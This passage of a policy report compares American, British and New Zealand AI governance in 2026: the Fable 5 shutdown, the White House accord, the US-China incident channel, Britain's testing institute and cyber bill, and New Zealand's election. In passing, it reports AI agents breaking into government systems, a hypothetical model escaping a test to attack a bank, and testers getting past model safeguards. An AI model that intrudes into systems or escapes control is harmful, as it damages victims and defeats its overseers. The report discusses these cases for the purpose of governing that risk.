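Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a cyber test would show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to pass it. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption long worked with public thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, but objects to a review with no published criteria or timelines, because its outcome can depend on a company's relations with the White House.

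### Two withdrawn models and a delayed one

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model anyone could use, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

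The government acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use the model for cybersecurity tasks it was meant to refuse. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them and turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that other models already offered the same ability and that defenders used it routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the shutdown.

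Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council piece argues that these private terms gave the next company no guidance and that Congress should set a clear procedure in law.

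The legal basis for the shutdown is also uncertain. American export rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, these rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because its future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But in May 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

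OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). De Mooy reports that this stage lasted two weeks and that the government never published how it chose the organisations.

Conner and the Center for American Progress both call the result a de facto licensing system. The term fairly describes what companies now face, though it overstates the law, since no statute requires a developer to get permission and the June order disclaims any such requirement. A developer that declines to cooperate knows that the government has already shut down one company's models at a few hours' notice. A formal licence would at least have published criteria and a decision the company could challenge.

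Stratfor's analysts warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The administration usually makes the same objection to AI regulation, and it is especially strong here because companies cannot plan for rules they have not seen. The White House evidently thought some models were dangerous enough to restrict despite these drawbacks.

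### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies that day to use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company training frontier models should have:

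- internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

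The signatories of the Call for Control asked for testing before deployment. The accord goes further in one respect, because its controls also apply during training. They explicitly cover models that get into other people's systems, the kind of failure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed.

The external audit is a limited check, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing the model. The signatories also did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). They set no penalties and did not promise to tell other countries about incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to "self-police", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms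 have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories did leave open whether the four steps could become law.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord left companies room to innovate, including on safety, but the missed deadlines after Seoul support Pascal's view.

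The administration has followed up, however. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee should aim to meet by then. An assessor could soon check whether the companies have hired auditors, but could judge the quality of the audits only if somebody publishes them.

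### The arrangement with China on AI incidents

The administration has itself pursued only one international commitment on AI risk, with China. Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI alongside trade in September, just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Roytburg observed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the talks were going on while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

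At the end of the visit, on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

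Trump's public position then changed more than once. Within a week of the visit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In November, Bessent gave the fullest official account of the arrangement in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

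Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements after the talks mentioned this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would matter a great deal for the risk of war, but it does not add any testing of commercial models.

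A warning channel is useful even between rivals that don't trust each other. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might, without a warning, think the United States had attacked deliberately. Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to prevent such misunderstandings. But a government can pass on only what it knows. In the Australian case, a hotline between capitals would have carried no warning before OpenAI reported the break-in.

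### What other governments gain from the American measures

The United States signed neither of the autumn calls, so it cannot breach them. An assessor can still ask whether American measures have the same effect as the duties in recent frameworks, and which of their effects reach other countries.

| Duty | Closest American measure | What reaches other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Models that American officials may have examined for cyber risks |
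| Independent evaluation | Government tests; external auditors under the accord | No right to the results |
| Capability thresholds | Classified cyber benchmark | No threshold that they can adopt or check |
| Incident reports | Channel with China; state laws in California and New York | Warnings to China, once the channel works |
| Common standards | Meetings between the accord's signatories; planned exchange with China | Nothing binding |
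| Verification | None | Nothing |

The United States comes closest to fitting with international frameworks on testing. If NSA staff get enough access, their review is an independent evaluation of cyber risk. Other countries that buy the same model benefit when the developer fixes flaws found in the review, but they have to trust that the review was done well. The order contains no equivalent process for biological weapons or loss of control.

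Some American states are further along on incident reporting than federal policy is. The GCSP article notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents and that New York has set a notification window of about 72 hours. These reports go to state authorities, so an ally would learn of them only if somebody passed them on. The Action Plan discourages states from regulating AI. As a result, Australia, an ally that an American model broke into, had to rely on an email from the company, even though China has been promised a channel for AI warnings.

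Even strict domestic controls cannot provide shared standards, transparency to other states or verification, because each requires outsiders to see the rules or check the results. In the planned exchange of testing practices with China, each side would learn how the other says it tests models, but not whether a particular model had passed.

The answer to Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments therefore matters to other countries too. Australia's parliamentary committee hopes that the network of institutes can evaluate models that companies train abroad. If the American framework prevents developers from giving unreleased models to the British institute, for example, part of that plan fails, and the United States would be hindering a network it helped found. If the framework allows such sharing, it can fit with the network without a new treaty.

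Growth policy explains little of this gap. The government could keep every growth measure in the Action Plan and still publish an unclassified threshold, require developers to notify any country whose systems their models enter, and let allied institutes see test results. Notification would cost companies very little. The main obstacles are the administration's refusal to answer to outsiders and its wish to keep cyber capabilities secret. Verification would be harder to accept because inspectors might learn how American companies build their models, which could reduce the lead the plan is meant to protect.

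American growth policy may conflict more directly with the growth plans of other countries. KJZZ reports that at his press conference on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. If he carries this out, it will undercut the AI Opportunity Partnership, whose signatories hoped to make building data centres easier, and threaten projects such as the one near Sydney involving OpenAI.

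## Cooperation without a signature: the United Kingdom and New Zealand

Britain and New Zealand did not join the Call for Control either, but neither government objects to international rules as the Trump administration does. Two days after the Call's launch, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that governments "must start with safety", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). New Zealand signed the Paris summit statement in 2025, which Britain refused to sign.

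Neither the United Kingdom nor New Zealand was among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and there is no sign that either has joined since. The text that Finland's president published is still open to other leaders, but when the United Kingdom and Canada issued a joint statement on AI in October, they named only Canada's prime minister as a signatory. New Zealand has had a caretaker government since its election on 7 November, which leaves ministers little authority to take on new commitments.

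### Britain's growth plan

Britain's national strategy is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations that the investor Matt Clifford wrote and the government agreed to carry out in January 2025. The largest recommendations concern computing. The government promised to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. By the end of 2025 it had opened Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer in Bristol, and named growth zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England and Wales. Once a zone is named, a data centre there still needs investors, a building and a power supply.

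Clifford also advised the government to keep funding and expanding its safety institute, and to make regulators report each year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. The reporting duty could make a regulator reluctant to delay a product, but it does not stop anyone from testing a model. The plan's main measures do not guarantee developers a release date or rule out new laws. Britain could therefore carry out all of them and still do everything the Call's signatories asked for.

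### The promised AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It has governed since July 2024 but has not introduced a bill to create them. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government has no timetable for an AI law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked in September for comprehensive legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

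The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the minister was overstating the law (cited in Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which falls short of a ban.

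Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to training in Britain, but the models that worry his government come from abroad. Getty Images, for example, sued the developer Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image model, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law also doesn't require a foreign developer to test a model or report an incident.

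### What the cyber bill would add

The nearest thing to a British law on frontier AI is an amendment that the government tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Commentators disagree about what it would do. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. She says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

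Miller, in *Cyber security*, reads the amendment much more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in charge for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want a stricter law, but the minister's reply suggests that the government had not settled the clause's scope.

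Smith and Miller may both be partly right, because the government intends to fill in the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The amendment improves on what Narayan announced a week earlier. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained then that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). If the bill passes, ministers will have some kind of power, but developers will still have no clear duties until the regulations arrive.

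The bill's incident rules would not have helped much in a case like Australia's. Operators of essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but they can report only attacks they notice, and Australian officials had noticed nothing. Polo feared that the duty might apply only to victims, not AI companies. The bill currently excludes government services. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, ministers promised only to review that exclusion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

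Telecompaper also reports that the government wants to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). There are good security reasons for this limit, but it would exclude Singapore, Kenya, Japan and South Korea, which all belong to the institutes' network. The Call's signatories want governments to share incident reports, so one safety measure would hinder another for reasons unrelated to growth policy.

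### The work of the AI Security Institute

Britain contributes to international risk reduction mainly through its AI Security Institute. The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British institute therefore gets around $80 million a year, well over ten times what Australia plans to spend on its own institute. The November 2026 budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that is for testing, so an assessor should not count the whole sum as spending on frontier safety.

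The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the main results:

- Models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, and one finished an expert-level task for the first time.
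- Models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.
- The length of some hacking tasks that models could do alone was doubling about every eight months.
- Testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules. For an earlier generation it had taken them minutes. Even so, they got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

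Any government can use these findings, whether or not it has an institute or has signed anything. They are also useful for setting capability thresholds. But they go out of date quickly, and the institute can replace them only while developers keep sharing their newest models, which no British law in force requires them to do.

The institute also advises ministers. On 30 November Burnham had it publish a letter warning that, on the present course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

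### Why Britain did not sign

When Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, a government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Those objections do not fit the Call for Control well. Its signatories are concerned almost entirely with testing, incidents and the security of frontier models, so by Britain's own standard the government should have found the Call easier to sign.

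The relationship with Washington is the likelier explanation. The Armenian site mitk.am cites an unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking, who said that Burnham's team wanted more international cooperation but feared that formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, wrote that the institute has special access to American models, which is partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States.

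Jones nonetheless wanted Britain to sign. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and suggested Britain could sign, then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the text. He thought the two sides could agree on mandatory testing because Britain and America already lead in voluntary testing before release.

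Burnham preferred to remain outside. Before his first meeting with President Trump, he told reporters that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a doom-monger and embracing AI without further guardrails, and that he wanted to assure Trump of this. He also thought that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A broker has some reason not to sign one side's text, but the Call's signatories are hard to describe as one side, since they include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

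### The dispute over early access

On 23 September Miliband told the Security Council that the institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States. That same week, news broke that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American testers had checked them. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, American officials argued that the first safety checks should take place in the United States because the developers were American. The companies reportedly raised no objection. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

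The American argument had some merit. An unreleased model that can find flaws in software is a security risk wherever somebody tests it, and a government may reasonably want to know about flaws in its own systems first. But the White House could have asked to test the model first without halting a close ally's work.

Narayan lobbied against the block, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would again get the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the institute had by then resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to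 international safety work.

The British government seems to have thought that staying close to Washington would protect its access. Not signing the Call did not prevent the block, which came within days of the Call's launch. A defender of the policy could plausibly argue that good relations got the block lifted within weeks, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether signing would have changed the outcome.

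The White House also needed only a request, not a law or formal order, to stop the tests, because the developers depend far more on the American government than on the British one. Narayan said, when asked how durable the new arrangement was, that a country reliant on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

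A British testing law would only partly solve this. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer a commercial reason to cooperate. If the White House then told the developer to refuse, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments. Because its headquarters, staff and most of its computers are in the United States, it would probably leave the British market rather than defy the White House. Gina Neff, who directs a technology centre at Cambridge, argued for a law on domestic grounds, telling mitk.am's source that voluntary testing would be hard to defend to the British public if the leading companies stopped cooperating.

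Infosecurity Magazine reports that the American block covered all testing bodies outside the United States, so other countries could not have made up for the loss by sharing the work with Britain. Australia's parliamentary committee hopes to rely on foreign institutes to test models that companies train abroad, but for a few weeks that autumn only the American institute could have tested them. Reports of the reversal mention only Britain, so other governments should ask whether it also applies to their own institutes.

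### Partnerships with Canada and Norway

Britain has since signed agreements with two of the countries behind the Call. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that dates from 2024. According to the joint statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished, the two governments will develop security standards that each can recognise, share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

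The partnership suits both countries because Canada has strong researchers but a small institute with no right to access models, while Britain has experienced testers and, for the moment, access to the models. If British staff can share their findings with Canadian colleagues, Canada gets part of the independent evaluation it endorsed in the Call without waiting to pass its own law. But developers share unreleased models in confidence, and the joint statement does not settle how much of the results Britain may pass on.

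On 12 November Narayan signed a similar statement with Norway, a co-author of the Call. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ministers plan to share good practice in testing and look for ways British and Norwegian AI governance initiatives can reinforce each other. Most of the other items concern computing, defence and research. The statement creates no legal duties and the ministers committed only to "explore" the work, so Britain took on about as much obligation as it would have by signing the Call. Britain evidently does not object to working with the signatories on the same subjects.

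### The plan for the 2027 G20

Burnham's alternative to the Call is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 to adopt when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

- People keep control of AI systems, can tell when something is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how well developers manage those risks.
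- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The two guardrails on incidents and independent experts overlap heavily with the Call. Burnham has not proposed an international institution like the Call's, capability thresholds, or verification between states. The institute is to publish proposals for technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may be more demanding than the four guardrails.

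The G20's advantage is that it includes the United States, China, India and Japan, none of which signed the Call, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the companies that build frontier models. The disadvantage is that the G20 normally works by consensus, so Britain would again need American consent, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The other members could go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when it boycotted the summit, but their declaration would then lack American agreement, as the Call does.

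China might be easier to persuade. According to mitk.am, Aled Lloyd Owen of the non-profit Responsible AI said Burnham's appeal gives President Xi a chance to show how far he differs from the American government. Neff hoped Britain could act as a bridge between the two powers and offer the Americans third-party safety evaluations. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, did not expect a British-led initiative to be very powerful. She wanted Britain in the discussions but warned that France, Canada and the EU would push it aside if they could.

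Burnham's timetable is hard to reconcile with his own warnings. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that systems able to build their successors without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Yet the summit is a year away, and he wants common principles before an AI law. He accepted that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards before the summit. His government could start by using regulations under its cyber bill to require developers to report incidents.

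### New Zealand's light-touch strategy

New Zealand published its first national AI strategy in July 2025. In it, the government calls its policy "light-touch and principles-based" and hopes the country will become a "sophisticated adopter" of AI that others build. New Zealand has no AI-specific law. The government plans to update its privacy, consumer and human rights rules as needed, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

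New Zealand's strategy suits an economy that buys nearly all its AI from abroad. It puts opportunity first but contains few promises that could conflict with a risk framework, since the government did not rule out legislation. It also leaves most of a framework's tasks undone. New Zealand has no institute that can test a frontier model, and developers do not have to report incidents there unless a general rule applies, such as the duty to disclose privacy breaches.

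Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's centre-right National Party defended the strategy through the 2026 election campaign. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called it proportionate to the risks and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". She preferred to spread the work across departments rather than create a separate AI office or safety agency. She said this in October, weeks after Australia had disclosed a real incident in which an AI agent broke into one of its government systems.

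### Seymour's "fast follower" argument

David Seymour, the minister for regulation and leader of the libertarian ACT party, made the most developed case for waiting. He accepts that the risk could be serious. In a radio interview he recalled learning at engineering school that machines might reproduce their own intelligence by about 2035 and do things people could not control. But he thought New Zealand could not realistically influence how other countries regulate the industry. He said the country "certainly could" make its own rules, but its "best play" was probably to be a fast follower while others had the debate, according to an analysis in the Otago Daily Times.

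New Zealand can copy another country's AI rule only if that country first writes one worth copying, and someone in New Zealand notices it and judges whether it works. The EU has written such a rule, and Australia has promised to. Seymour wants a person in government to monitor developments overseas, which the Otago Daily Times analysis describes as close to endorsing the AI office that his opponents propose. National plans to spread the work across departments, without giving anyone the job of monitoring developments overseas.

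New Zealand should be able to copy the rule fairly quickly, because it has a single house of parliament and no states. Enforcing the rule would be harder, since the country has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office, but it could make up for this by accepting evaluations from foreign institutes, as Australia's parliamentary committee has suggested.

New Zealand has not been a particularly fast follower so far. By December 2026 the EU's duties had applied to developers for 16 months, and the New Zealand government had adopted nothing similar. It may be sensible to see how a law works before copying it, and the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026. New Zealand's record on deepfakes is weaker. Australia made it a federal crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent in 2024. New Zealand's bill on the subject began as a proposal by one member, ACT's Laura McClure, rather than as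 government policy, and it was still before a select committee in October 2026.

### What Labour and the Greens proposed

New Zealand's opposition Labour Party promised an Office of AI to coordinate the government's work, with a senior minister responsible for it. The party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) accuses National of leaving too many decisions to big technology companies and calls for the country to set its own rules. Labour also promised an online safety regulator, a ban on deepfake pornography made without consent, and human accountability for government decisions that affect people's access to services. News Wire reports that Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what the plan would cost.

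The Greens went further and wanted an AI office that would grow into an independent commission, public registers of the AI systems government agencies use, and audits of high-risk algorithms. They also wanted people to have a right to challenge decisions officials make with the help of AI.

In the commitments that News Wire describes, neither party proposed testing frontier models or requiring foreign developers to report incidents. Their plans would mainly have protected people from AI used by New Zealand's own government and businesses. Labour's office could have taken on the Call's agenda later, since a government with one responsible minister and a permanent staff can answer an international request more easily than one that splits the subject between departments. But Labour was also keen on growth, calling the opportunity "enormous" and promising to help small firms adopt AI.

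### The election and the policy since

The election on 7 November 2026 produced no majority. In the final count on 27 November, National and its partners ACT and New Zealand First had 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori had 58, and the new centrist Opportunity party won the other seven. The Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) reports that Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, appeared to concede, leaving Luxon as the only leader with a realistic chance of forming a government.

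AI policy has not changed since. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) explains that a caretaker government can carry on normal business but can take significant decisions alone only in an emergency. Coalition talks could continue into 2027, according to Reuters' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong*.

The Opportunity party could shift the policy a little. Its leader, Qiulae Wong, argued before the election that the government should lead on standards for using AI. The Rio Times' *New Zealand PM Softens Tone on New Party* reports that Luxon named AI as one subject on which the two parties could cooperate. But Wong's minimum demands for supporting a government concern competition, lobbying, health, climate and fishing, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon meets Opportunity’s Qiulae Wong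 ahead of possible pact*. Because AI is not among those demands, Opportunity could easily concede the issue in negotiations, and ACT and National both prefer the present approach.

### The case for each choice

The table compares what the two countries supply, whatever they have or haven't signed.

| Task in recent frameworks | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and independent evaluation | A large institute that tests models by agreement with developers | No institute; can use other countries' published results |
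| Incident reports | Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours; developers' duties undecided | General rules only, such as those on privacy breaches |
| Common standards | Technical proposals due before the G20 meeting in Miami; joint work with Canada | Would adopt standards that others write |
| Law on frontier AI | None in force; a power in the cyber bill is pending | None in force or planned by the caretaker government |

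The case for Britain's decision not to sign starts with its institute's early access to AI models, which lets British testers find flaws that developers can fix before release. Those fixes protect users in every country, including those that signed. Signing would only add Britain's name to a non-binding text. If it carried even a modest risk of losing early access, the world might be safer without Britain's signature. The G20 plan also supports the decision, because a government that hopes to bring Washington into an agreement has a reason not to start by joining one that Trump rejects.

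That argument was stronger before the September block, which showed that Washington might cut off access anyway. There is also no public sign that Washington punished Australia or Canada for signing. And the argument is about signatures, not laws, so it doesn't explain why Britain doesn't require developers to report incidents. Reporting would be a small burden on them, and Trump's own AI task force demanded it of American companies in October.

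Some people fear that such a law would make developers withhold their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no AI act, so something else must explain its 7%. The difference of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how many more releases might be delayed or withheld because of stricter EU rules, though those rules include more than the AI Act.

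New Zealand can defend waiting to legislate on the same grounds as Singapore, because its market is small, slightly smaller than Singapore's, and test methods are immature. Copying a proven foreign law later would probably be cheaper and produce a better law. It would also help other countries a little by enlarging the market in which the existing rule applies without giving developers another version to comply with.

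This position is weak because it depends entirely on others going first. If every buyer state waited, there would be no rule to follow. New Zealand also bears the risk while it waits, and its officials might never learn that a foreign model had entered their systems. It could reduce that risk cheaply by naming an office to receive reports and by accepting Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise with all countries.

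Seymour's argument is also about legislation, and it gives hardly any reason not to endorse the Call. Singapore signed without a general AI law, and Australia signed seven weeks before it announced duties for developers. Signing after them would have been a form of fast following. The next government could make the policy easier to judge by stating which foreign laws it is watching and when it will decide whether to copy them.

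## How these strategies have been judged abroad

Outsiders judge national AI strategies in three main ways. Research groups rank countries, policy institutes compare a few of them in detail, and other governments respond with speeches, agreements and refusals. Their judgments often conflict. Singapore is third on one well-known ranking and in the forties on another, while a Dutch study describes it as a compelling model for similar countries. An assessor therefore needs to know what criteria each judge used.

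### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI mainly measures whether governments protect people's rights. A South African think tank published the second edition in July 2026. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the researchers based their indicators on commitments in international texts such as the OECD principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. They then hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence.

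The evidence concerns government policy, the work of civil society groups, and national conditions that help or hinder both. It covers five subjects: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. Each country receives a score out of 100. Norway came first with 74.66, and the average was about 35.

The second edition distinguishes more strictly than the first between rules on paper and rules that officials carry out. The distinction matters because governments write strategies faster than they implement them. In the first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found national AI strategies in 39% of countries. By the second, 54% had a national AI policy or equivalent, but the researchers found evidence of implementation for only 55% of the frameworks in force.

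Britain's foreign ministry and the Canadian government helped pay for the index. Britain came seventh, but Canada scored only 55.17, behind Australia and Japan, so there is little sign that their funding improved their results.

A bigger problem is that the evidence stops at the end of September 2025. Australia scored 56.4 while its government was still officially considering mandatory guardrails, but the government stopped work on them two months later. The scores also leave out Canada's national strategy, the American restrictions of June 2026 and everything governments promised after the OpenAI break-ins.

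### What lies behind New Zealand's rank

New Zealand scored 45.81 and reportedly ranked 32nd among the 45 high-income countries in the index. That rank is plausible. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) ranks Nigeria 38th of all 135 countries, and Nigeria scored only slightly higher than New Zealand, at 45.93, so New Zealand was probably 39th overall. If both ranks are right, seven lower-income countries scored higher than New Zealand. Brazil, Colombia, the Kyrgyz Republic and Nigeria are four of them.

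New Zealand's score is in the top third of all countries but the bottom third of rich ones. The comparison with rich countries is fairer, since New Zealand can afford regulators and oversight bodies that many poorer countries cannot.

New Zealand most likely scored low because it had few rules written for AI and little time to carry out its plan. It published its strategy less than three months before the evidence period ended, and the accompanying guidance for businesses is voluntary. NZIIA's *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, a domestic critique, found that the guidance had useful material on bias, accuracy and human oversight, but summed up the strategy's message on regulation as "we won't regulate".

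The same critique describes Japan and Singapore as similarly relaxed. Singapore's score of 45.21 fits that explanation, but Japan scored 55.66, so a light-touch approach does not by itself guarantee a low score.

New Zealand was 43rd in the earlier edition, according to the University of Waikato's *NZ report card 2025* (2025). A rise of about four places is weak evidence of progress because the researchers changed their method between editions.

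The total score is also a poor guide to what New Zealand should do about frontier AI. Only 18% of countries require their government to disclose the algorithms it uses. New Zealand could probably gain points by passing such a rule. The rule would be worthwhile, but it would not make officials any better prepared for a foreign model breaking into their systems.

### Rankings of readiness and investment

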